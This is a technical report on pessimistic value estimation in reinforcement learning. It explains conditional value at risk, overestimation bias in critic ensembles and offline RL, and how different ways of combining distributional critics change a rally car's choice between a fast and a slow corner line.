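# Pessimistic value estimation from ensembles with conditional value at risk

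## Value functions, ensembles and conditional value at risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards how to act. Many agents rely on a critic, a learned function that estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. Developers often train several critics for the same task because any one can be badly wrong about situations that its training data barely covered.

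An agent with several critics has to combine their estimates into one value. Suppose five critics score a fast line through a corner. Four give it 10 and the fifth gives it −30, roughly the value of a crash. The average is 2, so if all five give a slower line 1, an agent that uses the average takes the fast line. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages only the worst fraction of the scores. Over the worst two of the five, the fast line's CVaR is −10, so an agent that uses CVaR takes the slower line. Whether that is the better choice depends on whether the fifth score reflects a real danger or a quirk of that critic's training, and the agent can't tell which from the five scores alone.

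### Returns, critics and the Bellman target

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard formalism. At each time step the agent is in a state s (for a car, its position, speed and camera image) and takes an action a (steering and throttle). It then receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means improving the policy. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

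The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It obeys a recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states and the policy's next actions a′. To train the critic with this recursion, the algorithm computes the Bellman target, r + γQ(s′, a′), after an observed step and moves Q(s, a) towards it. For example, if r is 1, γ is 0.9 and Q(s′, a′) is 20, the target is 19, and a Q(s, a) of 15 would increase. Repeating this update leads to the policy's true values in a problem small enough for an exact table of Q-values, but there is no such general guarantee with neural networks. Because the target includes the critic's own estimate, an error in Q(s′, a′) carries over to Q(s, a).

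Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms of this family, uses the highest-scoring next action in the target: r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Taking the maximum tends to select actions that the critic scores too high, which is one reason learned values tend to exceed the true ones. Searching every action for the maximum is impractical when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to output actions that the critic scores highly.

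In offline reinforcement learning, as Levine and colleagues define it, an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed dataset of transitions without interacting with the environment. A behaviour policy, which may be unknown, is used to collect the dataset once, and the learned policy is deployed only after training ends. The learned policy may prefer actions that the dataset lacks, and if the critic scores those actions too high, there is no new experience to correct it.

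Model-based reinforcement learning also learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. The agent can practise on trajectories that the model generates, or search through them for a good plan, which reduces the real driving needed. But each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so small errors can grow along the trajectory. Developers train ensembles of dynamics models for much the same reason that they train ensembles of critics.

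### Distributions of returns

A Q-value is a mean return, so it can hide a small risk of a crash. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a tenth-scale rally car to drive fast over rough ground. They describe its returns as typically having two modes, a likely high-return mode for normal runs and a rare low-return mode in which the car crashes or rolls over. The rare mode has little effect on the mean. A distributional critic therefore learns the whole return distribution Z(s, a), whose mean is the Q-value. The Bellman target is also a distribution, obtained by scaling the critic's distribution for the next state and action by γ and then shifting it by r.

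A network has to output this distribution in some finite form. One option, which the rally car's critics use, is bins. The designer fixes a grid of possible returns, say −50, −40 and so on up to 50, and the network outputs a probability for each. The shrunken and shifted target doesn't line up with the grid, so the algorithm first projects it back onto the grid points, then trains the network to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions.

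The other common option fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. The quantile at level u, written F⁻¹(u), is the return below which a fraction u of the outcomes fall, and the network outputs it for a range of levels. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train critics of this kind to predict accumulated costs. The training loss weights overestimates and underestimates differently. At level 0.1, an estimate that is too high gets weight 0.9 and one that is too low gets weight 0.1, so the loss is lowest when roughly a tenth of the targets fall below the estimate.

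Stachowicz and Levine reject the simpler choice of a normal distribution, which needs only a mean and a variance, because it can miss the long tail of failures that matters here.

### Ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of critics or dynamics models trained for the same task. If they all started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order, they would be copies. McCarthy and colleagues vary only the random initial weights, giving every critic the same architecture and experience. A developer can also train each member on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the full dataset. A sample as large as the original leaves out about 37% of the records. In the rally-car work, each member also trains towards a Bellman target built from its own estimates, so early differences can persist.

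Wide disagreement between ensemble members is a sign that the data contained little information about a given state and action. Training pushes every member towards the same answer on the states and actions in the data. It doesn't constrain their outputs elsewhere, so each member's answer there is an extrapolation that depends partly on its initial weights. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data were informative, because members that share an architecture and a dataset can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

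Uncertainty of this kind, which comes from a lack of data, is epistemic. Randomness in the environment itself, which more data would not remove, is aleatoric. For example, a car has taken a gravel corner a thousand times at 3 metres per second and rolled over fifty times, whenever a wheel caught a loose stone. The risk at that speed is aleatoric, because more laps would sharpen the estimate of 5% but wouldn't make the corner any safer. The car has never tried the corner at 6 metres per second, and it might never roll or might roll on most laps. This uncertainty is epistemic, because a few dozen laps would greatly reduce it.

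A good ensemble of distributional critics would distinguish the two cases. For the slow lap, all members would output roughly the same distribution, with a small peak at the return from a crash. For the fast lap, they would output different distributions, each of which might be narrow. Critics that output a single number can't show the spread in the slow lap's returns, because each critic averages over the effect of the loose stones.

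Stachowicz and Levine also count uncertainty from new data that the network has received but not yet fitted as epistemic. They argue that epistemic uncertainty causes more of the catastrophic failures during training, and that aleatoric uncertainty dominates once the policy has settled. Pessimistic methods treat disagreement between critics as a reason for caution, but McCarthy and colleagues use it to encourage exploration. They subtract the standard deviation across critics at each quantile level from the predicted cost, so that their agent explores places where the cost might turn out lower than expected.

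### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Let Z be an uncertain return and α a fraction between 0 and 1. The value at risk, VaR_α(Z), is the α-quantile of Z, which is the smallest number z such that Z ≤ z with probability at least α. The conditional value at risk, CVaR_α(Z), is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. If Z is continuous, this is the mean of Z given that Z ≤ VaR_α(Z).

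Sign conventions and notation vary across the literature. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) uses losses, where the bad tail is the upper one, and gives the level as a confidence β, so β = 0.9 corresponds to a tail fraction of α = 0.1. McCarthy and colleagues use α for the tail fraction in one formula and for its complement in another. Everything below is for rewards, with α as the fraction of worst outcomes.

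Three formulas give the same number, and each is useful for something different.

The first averages the quantile function over the levels from 0 to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, credits this form to Acerbi. The form suits quantile critics. If a critic outputs 20 equally spaced quantiles, CVaR at 0.1 is approximately the average of the lowest two.

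The second form is a maximisation, which Rockafellar and Uryasev proved in its mirror image for losses:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over a of { a − E[(a − Z)₊] / α }

The term (a − Z)₊ is the shortfall of Z below a, and it is zero when Z is above a. Raising a by a small step adds that step to the expression through the first term and subtracts the step times P(Z < a)/α through the second. The expression therefore rises while P(Z < a) is less than α and falls once it is greater. It reaches its maximum, which equals CVaR, when a is the value at risk.

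With this form, the user does not have to find the quantile first. Given sampled returns, they replace the expectation with an average over the samples and maximise a concave, piecewise linear function of the single variable a. The decision can also be optimised together with a. This was Rockafellar and Uryasev's aim, and they used it to choose investment portfolios by linear programming. Rockafellar also notes that the formula for the optimal a is equivalent to the one behind quantile regression, which is used to train quantile critics.

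The third form describes CVaR as a worst case. An adversary may change the probabilities of the outcomes, subject to one limit: no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as before. CVaR is the lowest mean that the adversary can reach:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over Q of E[QZ], where 0 ≤ Q ≤ 1/α and E[Q] = 1

Q is the factor by which each outcome's probability changes. The adversary's best plan is to put the largest allowed factor on the worst outcomes until the total probability reaches 1. At that point a fraction α of the original probability has been used up, so the new mean is the mean of the worst fraction α. Rockafellar motivates sets of alternative probabilities like this one by a reluctance to trust the original probabilities fully. A smaller α allows more distrust. (His tutorial prints the limit as 1/α even though it elsewhere uses α for the confidence level; the limit is right when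 α is the tail fraction.)

### A worked example

Suppose a lap has three possible results:

- a crash, with return −50 and probability 0.05
- a spin, with return 10 and probability 0.25
- a clean lap, with return 20 and probability 0.70

The mean is 14.

By the first form, CVaR at 0.1 is the average return over the worst tenth of the probability. The crash accounts for 0.05 of probability and the spin for the other 0.05, so CVaR is (0.05 × −50 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = −20. At 0.5, the worst half includes all the probability of the crash and the spin, plus 0.20 from the clean lap, so CVaR is (−2.5 + 2.5 + 4) / 0.5 = 8.

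For the second form, it is enough to try a at the three possible returns, because the expression is a straight line between them.

| a | a − E[(a − Z)₊]/α at α = 0.1 | the same at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −50 | −50 |
| 10 | −20 | 4 |
| 20 | −40 | 8 |

The largest entries are −20 and 8, as before. In the middle row, for instance, the expected shortfall below 10 is 0.05 × 60 = 3. Dividing it by 0.1 and 0.5 gives 30 and 6, so the entries are 10 − 30 = −20 and 10 − 6 = 4.

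The example also shows that the textbook phrase "the average below the value at risk" is imprecise. VaR at 0.1 is 10. The average of all outcomes at or below 10 is 0, and the average of those strictly below 10 is −50, but neither is the CVaR. The definition that Stachowicz and Levine print uses the strict inequality, which works for continuous returns but not when a single outcome has positive probability. The 1999 paper assumed that this never happens, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to discrete distributions. The solution, as in the calculation above, is to count only as much of the probability at the VaR as the fraction α requires. Anyone who works with ensembles needs this version, because the scores from five critics form a discrete distribution with probability 0.2 on each score.

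Value at risk (VaR) also does not reflect how bad the outcomes in the tail are, because it marks only where the tail begins. At level 0.1 it is 10 whether the crash outcome is −50 or −5,000. VaR can jump when α changes slightly. Increasing α from 0.05 to 0.06 moves VaR from −50 to 10, while CVaR moves only from −50 to −40. CVaR changes continuously with α, from the mean at α = 1 down towards the worst possible outcome as α approaches 0.

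The complaint about bell curves also holds for this lap. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts the average of the worst 5% near −18, but the true average is −50.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For rewards, the first is that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the measure. The second is that multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the measure by that number. The third is that if one return is never lower than another, its measure isn't lower either. The fourth is that the measure of a sum of two returns is at least the sum of their separate measures, so combining risks never makes them look worse. CVaR has all four properties, but value at risk has only the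 first three. For example, suppose two cars crash independently, each with probability 0.08, and a crash returns −100 while a clean run returns 0. At level 0.1, the value at risk of each car is 0, because the probability of a crash is below 0.1. The chance that at least one car crashes is about 15%, so the value at risk of the total is −100. CVaR at the same level is −80 for each car and about −106 for the total, which is better than the separate values' sum of −160. Rockafellar points out that following value at risk could lead to advice against diversifying.

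The fourth property applies to sums of returns and is easy to confuse with a similar inequality for mixtures. A sum adds both returns, whereas a mixture yields one of them at random. The CVaR of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the separate CVaRs, which is the reverse of the inequality for sums. Stachowicz and Levine give the mixture inequality in notation that reads as a weighted sum of returns, but with rewards it holds only for mixtures. Drawing one ensemble member at random and then an outcome from its distribution produces a mixture.

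## Why learned values come out too high

An agent that takes the highest-scoring action favours actions with high values, but it also favours actions whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose each score Q̂(a) is the action's true value plus an error that is zero on average. The highest score is never below the score of the truly best action, so its average is never below that action's true value:

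E[max Q̂(a)] ≥ max E[Q̂(a)]

The two sides are equal only if the same action has the top score every time. The difference is known as maximisation bias, and Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to work by Thrun and Schwartz in 1993 and van Hasselt in 2010. Smith and Winkler described a closely related effect, the optimizer's curse, in 2006. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as the tendency of the chosen option to turn out worse than predicted. The average shortfall is at least as large as the maximisation bias, because the chosen option can't be worth more than the best one.

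### Ten actions that are all worth 0

Suppose an agent chooses the action with the highest score from ten actions, all truly worth 0, and its critic scores each with an independent standard normal error. The chance that all ten scores are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This chance is one half at x = 1.50, so the median score of the chosen action is 1.50.

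Now suppose the agent has five critics with independent errors. The mean of their scores has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the median for the chosen action falls in the same proportion, to 0.67. If the agent uses the lowest of the five scores instead, the chance that all ten actions score below x is [1 − (1 − Φ(x))⁵]¹⁰. This equals one half at x = −0.21, so the median for the chosen action is −0.21.

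| Median score of the chosen action | 10 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 1.50 | 2.46 |
| Mean of five critics | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Minimum of five critics | −0.21 | 0.33 |

Averaging critics divides the bias by only the square root of their number, so reducing it to 0.1 with ten actions would take about 225 critics. This estimate assumes that their errors are independent. Critics that learn from the same data share some of their error, and averaging does not reduce the shared part.

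The minimum overcorrects with ten actions and undercorrects with a hundred. Its correction depends on the number of critics, but the bias also depends on the number of actions, so there is no reason for the two to cancel. (With four critics and ten actions they nearly do, at −0.02, but that is a coincidence.)

Scoring errors do harm when they are uneven, because raising every score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose a car has one well-tested line worth exactly 0, which the critic scores correctly, and ten barely tested lines worth −1 each, which it scores with independent standard normal errors. Each bad line has a 16% chance of scoring above 0, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 82%. The agent therefore usually picks a bad line, even though every score is right on average.

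### How Bellman targets spread the error

Q-learning takes this maximum inside the Bellman target, so the critic learns the bias. In a longer version of the example, the agent moves through a long chain of states. In each state, all ten actions give a reward of 0 and lead to the same next state, so every true value is 0. Each score gets a fresh standard normal error. In the last state, the top score averages 1.54. One step earlier, all ten targets are too high by γ × 1.54 on average, and the maximum over the new errors adds another 1.54. Far from the end, the average overestimate of the top score approaches 1.54/(1 − γ), which is 154 when γ is 0.99.

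The total is about 69 when the shared target is the mean of five critics and about −19 when it is their minimum, so underestimates build up too. Real errors are not independent or equal in size, so these totals illustrate the mechanism but don't predict its strength. Actor-critic methods have the same problem because training the actor also searches for high scores.

If the agent can still act, the developer can measure the bias. Kuznetsov and colleagues compared their critics' scores with the rewards that followed in recent trajectories, then strengthened the correction when the scores were too high and weakened it when they were too low. This usually worked about as well as searching over fixed settings. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, one version had an average bias closer to zero than three fixed settings but performed considerably worse. The researchers suggest that a single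 correction for all states may be too inflexible. That fits the example of the eleven lines, where the average error was zero but the agent's choice depended on which scores were wrong.

### What changes with a fixed dataset

An online agent partly corrects its overestimates just by driving. If it overrates a fast line, it tends to drive that line, collect a poor return and lower its estimate. It doesn't test the lines it underrates, because it avoids them. An offline agent can't test any line during training, so an overestimate can remain until training ends.

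Levine and colleagues call distributional shift one of the central challenges of offline learning: the learned policy meets different states and actions from those in the dataset. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, describe the resulting extrapolation error, which is large where the data cover states and actions poorly and spreads through the Bellman targets. Suppose the dataset has thousands of laps on the straight before a corner, but none that enter the corner at 6 metres per second. The critic extrapolates and scores the fast entry at 30, when its true value is −20. If the straight is ten steps earlier, with no rewards along the way and γ = 0.99, the targets pass a score of about 27 back to it. The thousands of laps don't correct this error because they contain no data on what happens after a fast entry.

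A few lucky records can also make learned values too high. If the dataset contains only two laps on an unusual line and both happened to go well, the line's average is high and no other laps bring it down. Jin and colleagues use the term "spurious correlation" for this chance association between a high reward and a trajectory that has nothing to do with the best policy.

### Errors in a learned model

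A learned dynamics model doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent then maximises over the model's predictions. Suppose the training laps all stayed below 4 metres per second and the model wrongly predicts that the tyres grip just as well at 6. Every plan that takes a corner at 6 then looks faster than it is, and a search for the best plan will tend to return one of them. Researchers call this model exploitation.

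More search can increase the overestimate. If 10,000 plans are all worth 0 and the model predicts each one's return with an independent standard normal error, the highest prediction has a median of 3.8, compared with 1.5 for ten plans. The real figure would be lower because similar plans share errors, but an optimiser that tunes a policy inside a model for thousands of steps in effect searches a very large set of plans.

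*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) bounds the value errors that come from errors in a learned model. If the reward function is known and the agent computes its Q-values inside the model, those values violate the true Bellman equation at a state and action by at most γ times the largest possible return times the total difference between the predicted and true next-state probabilities. Training makes that difference small on average over the dataset, but, as with a critic's errors, not necessarily where a policy leaves the dataset.

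### Why a penalty helps

The theoretical case for pessimism is easiest to see in a bandit, a problem with a single decision and no later states. Let R(a) be an action's true mean reward and R̂(a) its estimate, and suppose there is a penalty b(a) that covers the error, so that |R̂(a) − R(a)| ≤ b(a) for every action. The agent chooses the action â with the highest lower bound R̂(a) − b(a). Then for any other action a:

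R(â) ≥ R̂(â) − b(â) ≥ R̂(a) − b(a) ≥ R(a) − 2b(a)

The first and last steps hold because the penalty covers the error, and the middle step holds because â has the highest lower bound. The agent therefore loses at most 2b(a) compared with choosing a, however badly it has estimated the other actions. Without the penalty, the same argument gives a loss of up to b(a) + b(â), and b(â) can be huge because the estimation error may be what led the agent to choose â.

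Suppose a car has driven line A 400 times and line B 4 times. Line A is worth 1.0 and its estimate is 0.95. Line B is worth 0.3, but after a few lucky laps its estimate is 1.2. An agent that trusts the estimates takes B and gets 0.7 less than A is worth. A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty of 0.1 from A's estimate and 1 from B's, compares 0.85 with 0.2, and takes A.

Jin and colleagues extend the argument to many steps. They show that the gap between the optimal policy's return and the learned policy's return has three parts:

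- overestimation along the trajectories that the learned policy follows
- underestimation along the trajectories that the optimal policy would follow
- optimisation error, which adds nothing to the gap if the learned policy always takes its highest-scoring action

The overestimation is the hard part to control, since the algorithm uses the same data to estimate the values and to choose the policy. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, fits each Bellman target by regression and subtracts b(s, a) from the result before using it in the next target. If b covers the regression error, no score is above its true Bellman target, so the first part can't be positive. The price is more underestimation, but by at most 2b at each step. With discounting, in the version that Jiang and Xie present, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

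J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ γᵗ E[b(s_t, a_t)]

where J is the expected return and the average is over the states and actions that π visits. The comparison policy π doesn't have to be optimal. If the data cover the best policy poorly and a decent one well, the learned policy can still compete with the decent one.

Jiang and Xie measure coverage with a coefficient, C_π. For each state and action, they divide the share of time that a policy π spends there by that pair's share of the dataset, and C_π is the largest of these ratios. If a policy spends 1% of its time on a manoeuvre that makes up 0.01% of the data, C_π is at least 100. If the data lack the manoeuvre, C_π is infinite. In their bounds, the loss grows with √(C_π/n), where n is the number of recorded transitions, so a coefficient 100 times as large takes 100 times as much data to offset.

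C is the largest coefficient among all candidate policies for a method that picks the policy with the highest estimated return, but only the comparison policy's coefficient for the pessimistic version. The first can be much larger than the second. In a decision tree with two actions at each of 20 steps, each path is a separate policy, so there are about a million policies, and no dataset can bring the largest coefficient below that number.

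Pessimism doesn't add information to the data, however. Jin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the loss caused by poor coverage of the optimal policy. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such bounds, Steier (2025) likewise writes that an infinite coverage coefficient rules out reliable improvement unless the developer can add assumptions.

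### What the guarantee assumes

The main assumption is that the penalty bounds the error. Jin and colleagues require this bound to hold simultaneously for every state and action, with high probability. If the penalty is too small for even one attractive action, the agent can choose that action because its value is still overestimated, and the first inequality in the chain no longer holds.

A valid penalty can also be too large to be useful. In a bandit, subtracting the largest possible return from every action's estimated value certainly covers the error, but it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged and makes the bound uninformative. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore treats finding a small enough valid penalty as the problem that remains once the theory is established.

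For linear regression, the penalty can be calculated with a formula. In the special case of a table with one entry per state-action pair, the penalty is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair appears in the data and β sets the confidence level. A pair with 399 records gets a penalty of β/20, and a pair with none gets β.

Neural networks have no comparable formula. According to Jiang and Xie, a common workaround is to apply the linear formula to the network's last layer, but the guarantee then no longer holds. Using disagreement between ensemble members as the penalty has the same weakness, because the theory does not ensure that the disagreement exceeds the error.

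The dataset must also come from the environment in which the policy will run, although Jin and colleagues allow whoever collected it to choose actions in any way, even adversarially. The function class must be rich enough to represent the true target of each regression. Pessimistic value iteration requires this for the target that any value function would produce, which is a strong condition. With linear functions, it holds only in environments whose transitions and rewards are linear in the same features.

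### The batch-bandit objection

These results show that pessimism works under certain conditions, but not that the alternatives do worse. Xiao and colleagues tested that in a batch bandit, where the agent gets a fixed number of past rewards nᵢ from each action i and then chooses once. They compared rules that pick the action with the highest value of

average reward + c/√nᵢ

The rule is pessimistic when c is negative, greedy when c is zero and optimistic when c is positive. The performance measure was regret, the expected difference between the best action's mean reward and the chosen action's.

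All three rules turned out to be nearly optimal in the worst case. For any c within the usual confidence range, the worst-case regret is at most about 1/√(the smallest nᵢ), up to a logarithmic factor. The least-tested action might be very good or very bad, so a pessimist can lose about as much by avoiding it as an optimist can by choosing it. For instance, if a barely tested line is worth 1 but its estimate has a standard normal error, and a well-tested line is worth 0, a greedy agent takes the better line 84% of the time, while an agent that subtracts two standard deviations takes it only 16% of the time.

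Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem where the ratio of its regret to that of some other sensible rule has no upper limit as the data grow. In the pair of problems that their proof constructs, however, this ratio compares two negligible losses, since the greedy rule's regret is already below one in a million once each action has 100 observations. The worst-case result is the stronger objection, because it means that a proof of worst-case optimality is no reason to prefer pessimism to greed in a bandit.

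The reply is that real datasets are rarely the worst case, and much of the support for it comes from the same paper. Pessimism does well whenever the well-tested actions include a good one. Optimism needs thorough tests of every action worse than some good one, and data from a competent driver is unlikely to include them. If the well-tested actions are a random five out of ten, the pessimistic rule has a lower regret bound than the optimistic rule in at least 99.6% of cases. Simulation results were consistent with the bounds. With 100 actions, pessimism did better when the data came mostly from the best or tenth-best action, and optimism did better when the good actions were the rarely tested ones. With only two actions, each rule did better on half of the problems.

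Xiao and colleagues then divide each problem's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. By this measure, pessimism is nearly optimal and the other two rules can be arbitrarily bad. But the measure gives most weight to problems where the data are informative about the best action, so relying on it partly assumes what the reply has to show. The result is useful for describing when to be pessimistic, but it only weakly supports being pessimistic in general.

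*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) covers datasets ranging from expert data to data spread evenly over everything. In contextual bandits, where the agent sees a situation before it chooses, the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks at the best possible rate across that range. With N records, that rate is roughly 1/N near the expert end and 1/√N in the typical offline case. The rule needs no information about which kind of data it has. In plain bandits with near-expert data, however, it can't achieve the best rate without that information.

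Jiang and Xie point out that the policy with the best worst-case return generally differs from the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Maximizing a lower confidence bound favors the policy with the best worst-case return. A developer who already has an acceptable policy may care about neither criterion. In *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) keep a set of dynamics models that fit the data and choose the policy that maximizes the smallest advantage over a reference policy across those models. Since the reference policy has zero advantage over itself in every model, the chosen policy's smallest advantage is at least zero. If the set contains the true model, the chosen policy is therefore no worse than the reference in the real environment.

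## How averaging an ensemble differs from taking its lower tail

A pessimistic agent needs to penalize its value estimates heavily where data are scarce. An ensemble can provide this penalty, but only if the agent combines the members in a way that preserves the differences between their estimates. An ensemble of distributional critics has two kinds of spread, because each member predicts a distribution of returns and these distributions differ across members. The agent can average over either spread or take its lower tail, and these choices can lead to different actions.

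### Five summaries of one ensemble

Suppose N members each output a return distribution for the same state and action. Let Zᵢ be a return from member i's distribution and μᵢ its mean. There are five natural summaries:

- The mean of means is the ordinary average, (1/N) Σ μᵢ.
- The average CVaR is (1/N) Σ CVaR_α(Zᵢ). It takes the lower tail within each member and averages across members.
- The CVaR of the means averages within each member and takes the lower tail of the N means.
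- The pooled CVaR is CVaR_α(Ẑ), where Ẑ is the pool: draw a member at random, then draw a return from its distribution.
- The composite CVaR takes the lower tail twice, first within each member and then across the N results.

Eriksson, Basu and colleagues introduced composite risk in *SENTINEL* (2021) for agents that face both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They allow a different risk measure for each kind of uncertainty and prove that composite risk is coherent if both measures are. This report uses CVaR at the same α for both. Their "additive risk" corresponds to the average CVaR.

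The pooled CVaR has the most direct interpretation. If one member is right and all members are equally likely to be the right one, the pooled distribution is the correct forecast of the return, and the pooled CVaR is the mean of the worst fraction α of that distribution.

### A fast line and a slow line

A car can take a corner fast or slowly. For the fast line, four critics predict a return of 100 for certain, and the fifth predicts 0 or 100 with equal probability. For the slow line, all five predict 60 for certain. Let α be 0.1.

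The fifth critic's mean for the fast line is 50, so the mean of means is (4 × 100 + 50)/5 = 90. The worst tenth of its distribution contains only zeros, so its CVaR is 0 and the average CVaR is (4 × 100 + 0)/5 = 80. The lowest of the five means has probability 0.2, which more than covers the worst tenth, so the CVaR of the means is 50. In the pool, a return of 0 has probability 0.5/5 = 0.1. That exactly fills the worst tenth, so the pooled CVaR is 0. The composite CVaR is also 0, because the fifth critic's CVaR is the lowest of the five.

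An agent that uses the mean of means or the average CVaR therefore drives fast, and an agent that uses any of the other three drives slowly. The average CVaR is the easiest to misjudge because it is pessimistic about every critic's distribution, yet still scores the fast line higher. Four critics' scores of 100 outweigh the fifth's 0. Stachowicz and Levine show a similar simulated rollover, in which only one ensemble member predicts the failure and the overall mean stays high.

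The table adds a second version of the fast line, for which all five critics predict a 10% chance of a return of 0 and a 90% chance of a return of 100.

| Summary at α = 0.1 | Fast, one critic predicts 0 half the time | Fast, all five predict 0 a tenth of the time | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of means | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Average CVaR | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| CVaR of the means | 50 | 90 | 60 |
| Pooled CVaR | 0 | 0 | 60 |
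| Composite CVaR | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The average CVaR misses most of the danger when the critics disagree, and the CVaR of the means misses it when they agree. The pooled CVaR is 0 in both cases, but it can't distinguish them because both versions of the fast line produce the same pool. The pooled CVaR alone is therefore not enough for a developer who wants an agent that avoids unfamiliar corners but accepts known risks.

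The result also depends on α. For the original fast line, the pooled CVaR is 100 − 10/α for α ≥ 0.1, so it is 50 at α = 0.2 and 67 at α = 0.3, where the agent drives fast. The composite CVaR stays at 0 up to α = 0.2 and doesn't reach 60 until α = 0.5.

Adding critics has a similar effect if the new ones don't predict the crash. With ten critics, one of which predicts 0 half the time, the pooled CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50. With twenty it is 75, and the agent drives fast. One of N critics can fill the pool's worst fraction α only if α is at most 1/N, so enlarging the ensemble without reducing α makes a lone prediction of danger less influential.

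### Why pooling is at least as pessimistic as averaging CVaRs

The proof uses the maximisation formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev. Let gᵢ(a) = a − E[(a − Zᵢ)₊]/α, so that member i's CVaR is the largest value of gᵢ(a) over a. An expectation under a mixture is the average of the members' expectations, so for any fixed a the same expression for the pool is (1/N) Σ gᵢ(a). In other words, the expression is linear in the distribution. Therefore:

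CVaR_α(Ẑ) = max over a of (1/N) Σ gᵢ(a) ≤ (1/N) Σ max over a of gᵢ(a) = (1/N) Σ CVaR_α(Zᵢ)

The inequality holds because the left side is maximized over a single value of a shared by all members, while the right side is maximized over a separately for each member. In the fast-line example, the expression for each of the four confident critics has its maximum of 100 at a = 100. The fifth critic's expression is a − 0.5a/0.1 = −4a between 0 and 100, so its maximum is 0 at a = 0. At a shared value of 100, four of the expressions equal 100 and the fifth equals −400, so their average is 0. At a shared value of 0, all five equal 0.

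The two sides are equal exactly when the same value of a is best for every member. The best values of a for a distribution are its α-quantiles, so this means the members all share an α-quantile. If a distribution function is flat at height α, every number along the flat stretch is an α-quantile. *Large deviations for risk measures in finite mixture models* (2017) gives this condition as a case where the CVaR of a mixture is linear in the mixture's weights.

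Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proves the inequality by a different route. Expected shortfall is another name for CVaR, usually with the sign reversed so that a larger number means more risk. After finishing his proof, he found that Pertaia and Uryasev, in *Fitting heavy-tailed mixture models with CVaR constraints*, had already given a shorter one based on the optimisation formula. His own proof contains a lemma that shows how pooling redistributes influence among the members. Let αᵢ be the fraction of member i's distribution that falls in the pool's worst fraction α. These fractions average to α, and

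CVaR_α(Ẑ) = Σ (αᵢ / Nα) CVaR_αᵢ(Zᵢ)

The pooled CVaR is therefore a weighted average of the members' CVaRs, with each member evaluated at its own level αᵢ and weighted by its share of the pool's tail. For the fast line, half of the fifth critic's distribution falls in the pool's tail and none of the others' does. The fifth critic's weight is 0.5/(5 × 0.1) = 1, so the other critics have no influence on the pooled CVaR. The average CVaR gives each critic a weight of 0.2 regardless of its predictions.

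Value at risk has no such guarantee. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that CVaR is concave under mixtures but value at risk is neither convex nor concave. For the fast line, the pool's value at risk at level 0.1 is 0, below the members' average of 80. If the fifth critic's chance of a 0 falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the pool's value at risk jumps to 100 while the average stays at 80, so pooling would make the agent less cautious. The pooled CVaR in this case is 40.

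### The CVaR of the means and the full ordering

The pooled CVaR never exceeds the CVaR of the means either. For a fixed a, the shortfall (a − z)₊ is a convex function of z, so a member's expected shortfall is at least the shortfall of its mean:

E[(a − Zᵢ)₊] ≥ (a − μᵢ)₊

For example, the fifth critic's mean of 50 has no shortfall below a = 50, but its actual predictions of 0 and 100 have an expected shortfall of 25. Averaging the inequality over members, dividing by α and subtracting from a gives

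a − (1/Nα) Σ E[(a − Zᵢ)₊] ≤ a − (1/Nα) Σ (a − μᵢ)₊

for every a. The maximum of the left side over a is the pooled CVaR, and the maximum of the right side is the CVaR of the means.

The same result follows from second-order stochastic dominance, a standard ordering of uncertain returns. The pool is the distribution of the members' means plus zero-mean noise from the spread within each member, and adding such noise never raises a return's rank in this ordering. *Dual stochastic dominance and quantile risk measures* shows that decision models based on the mean and the tail average agree with this ordering.

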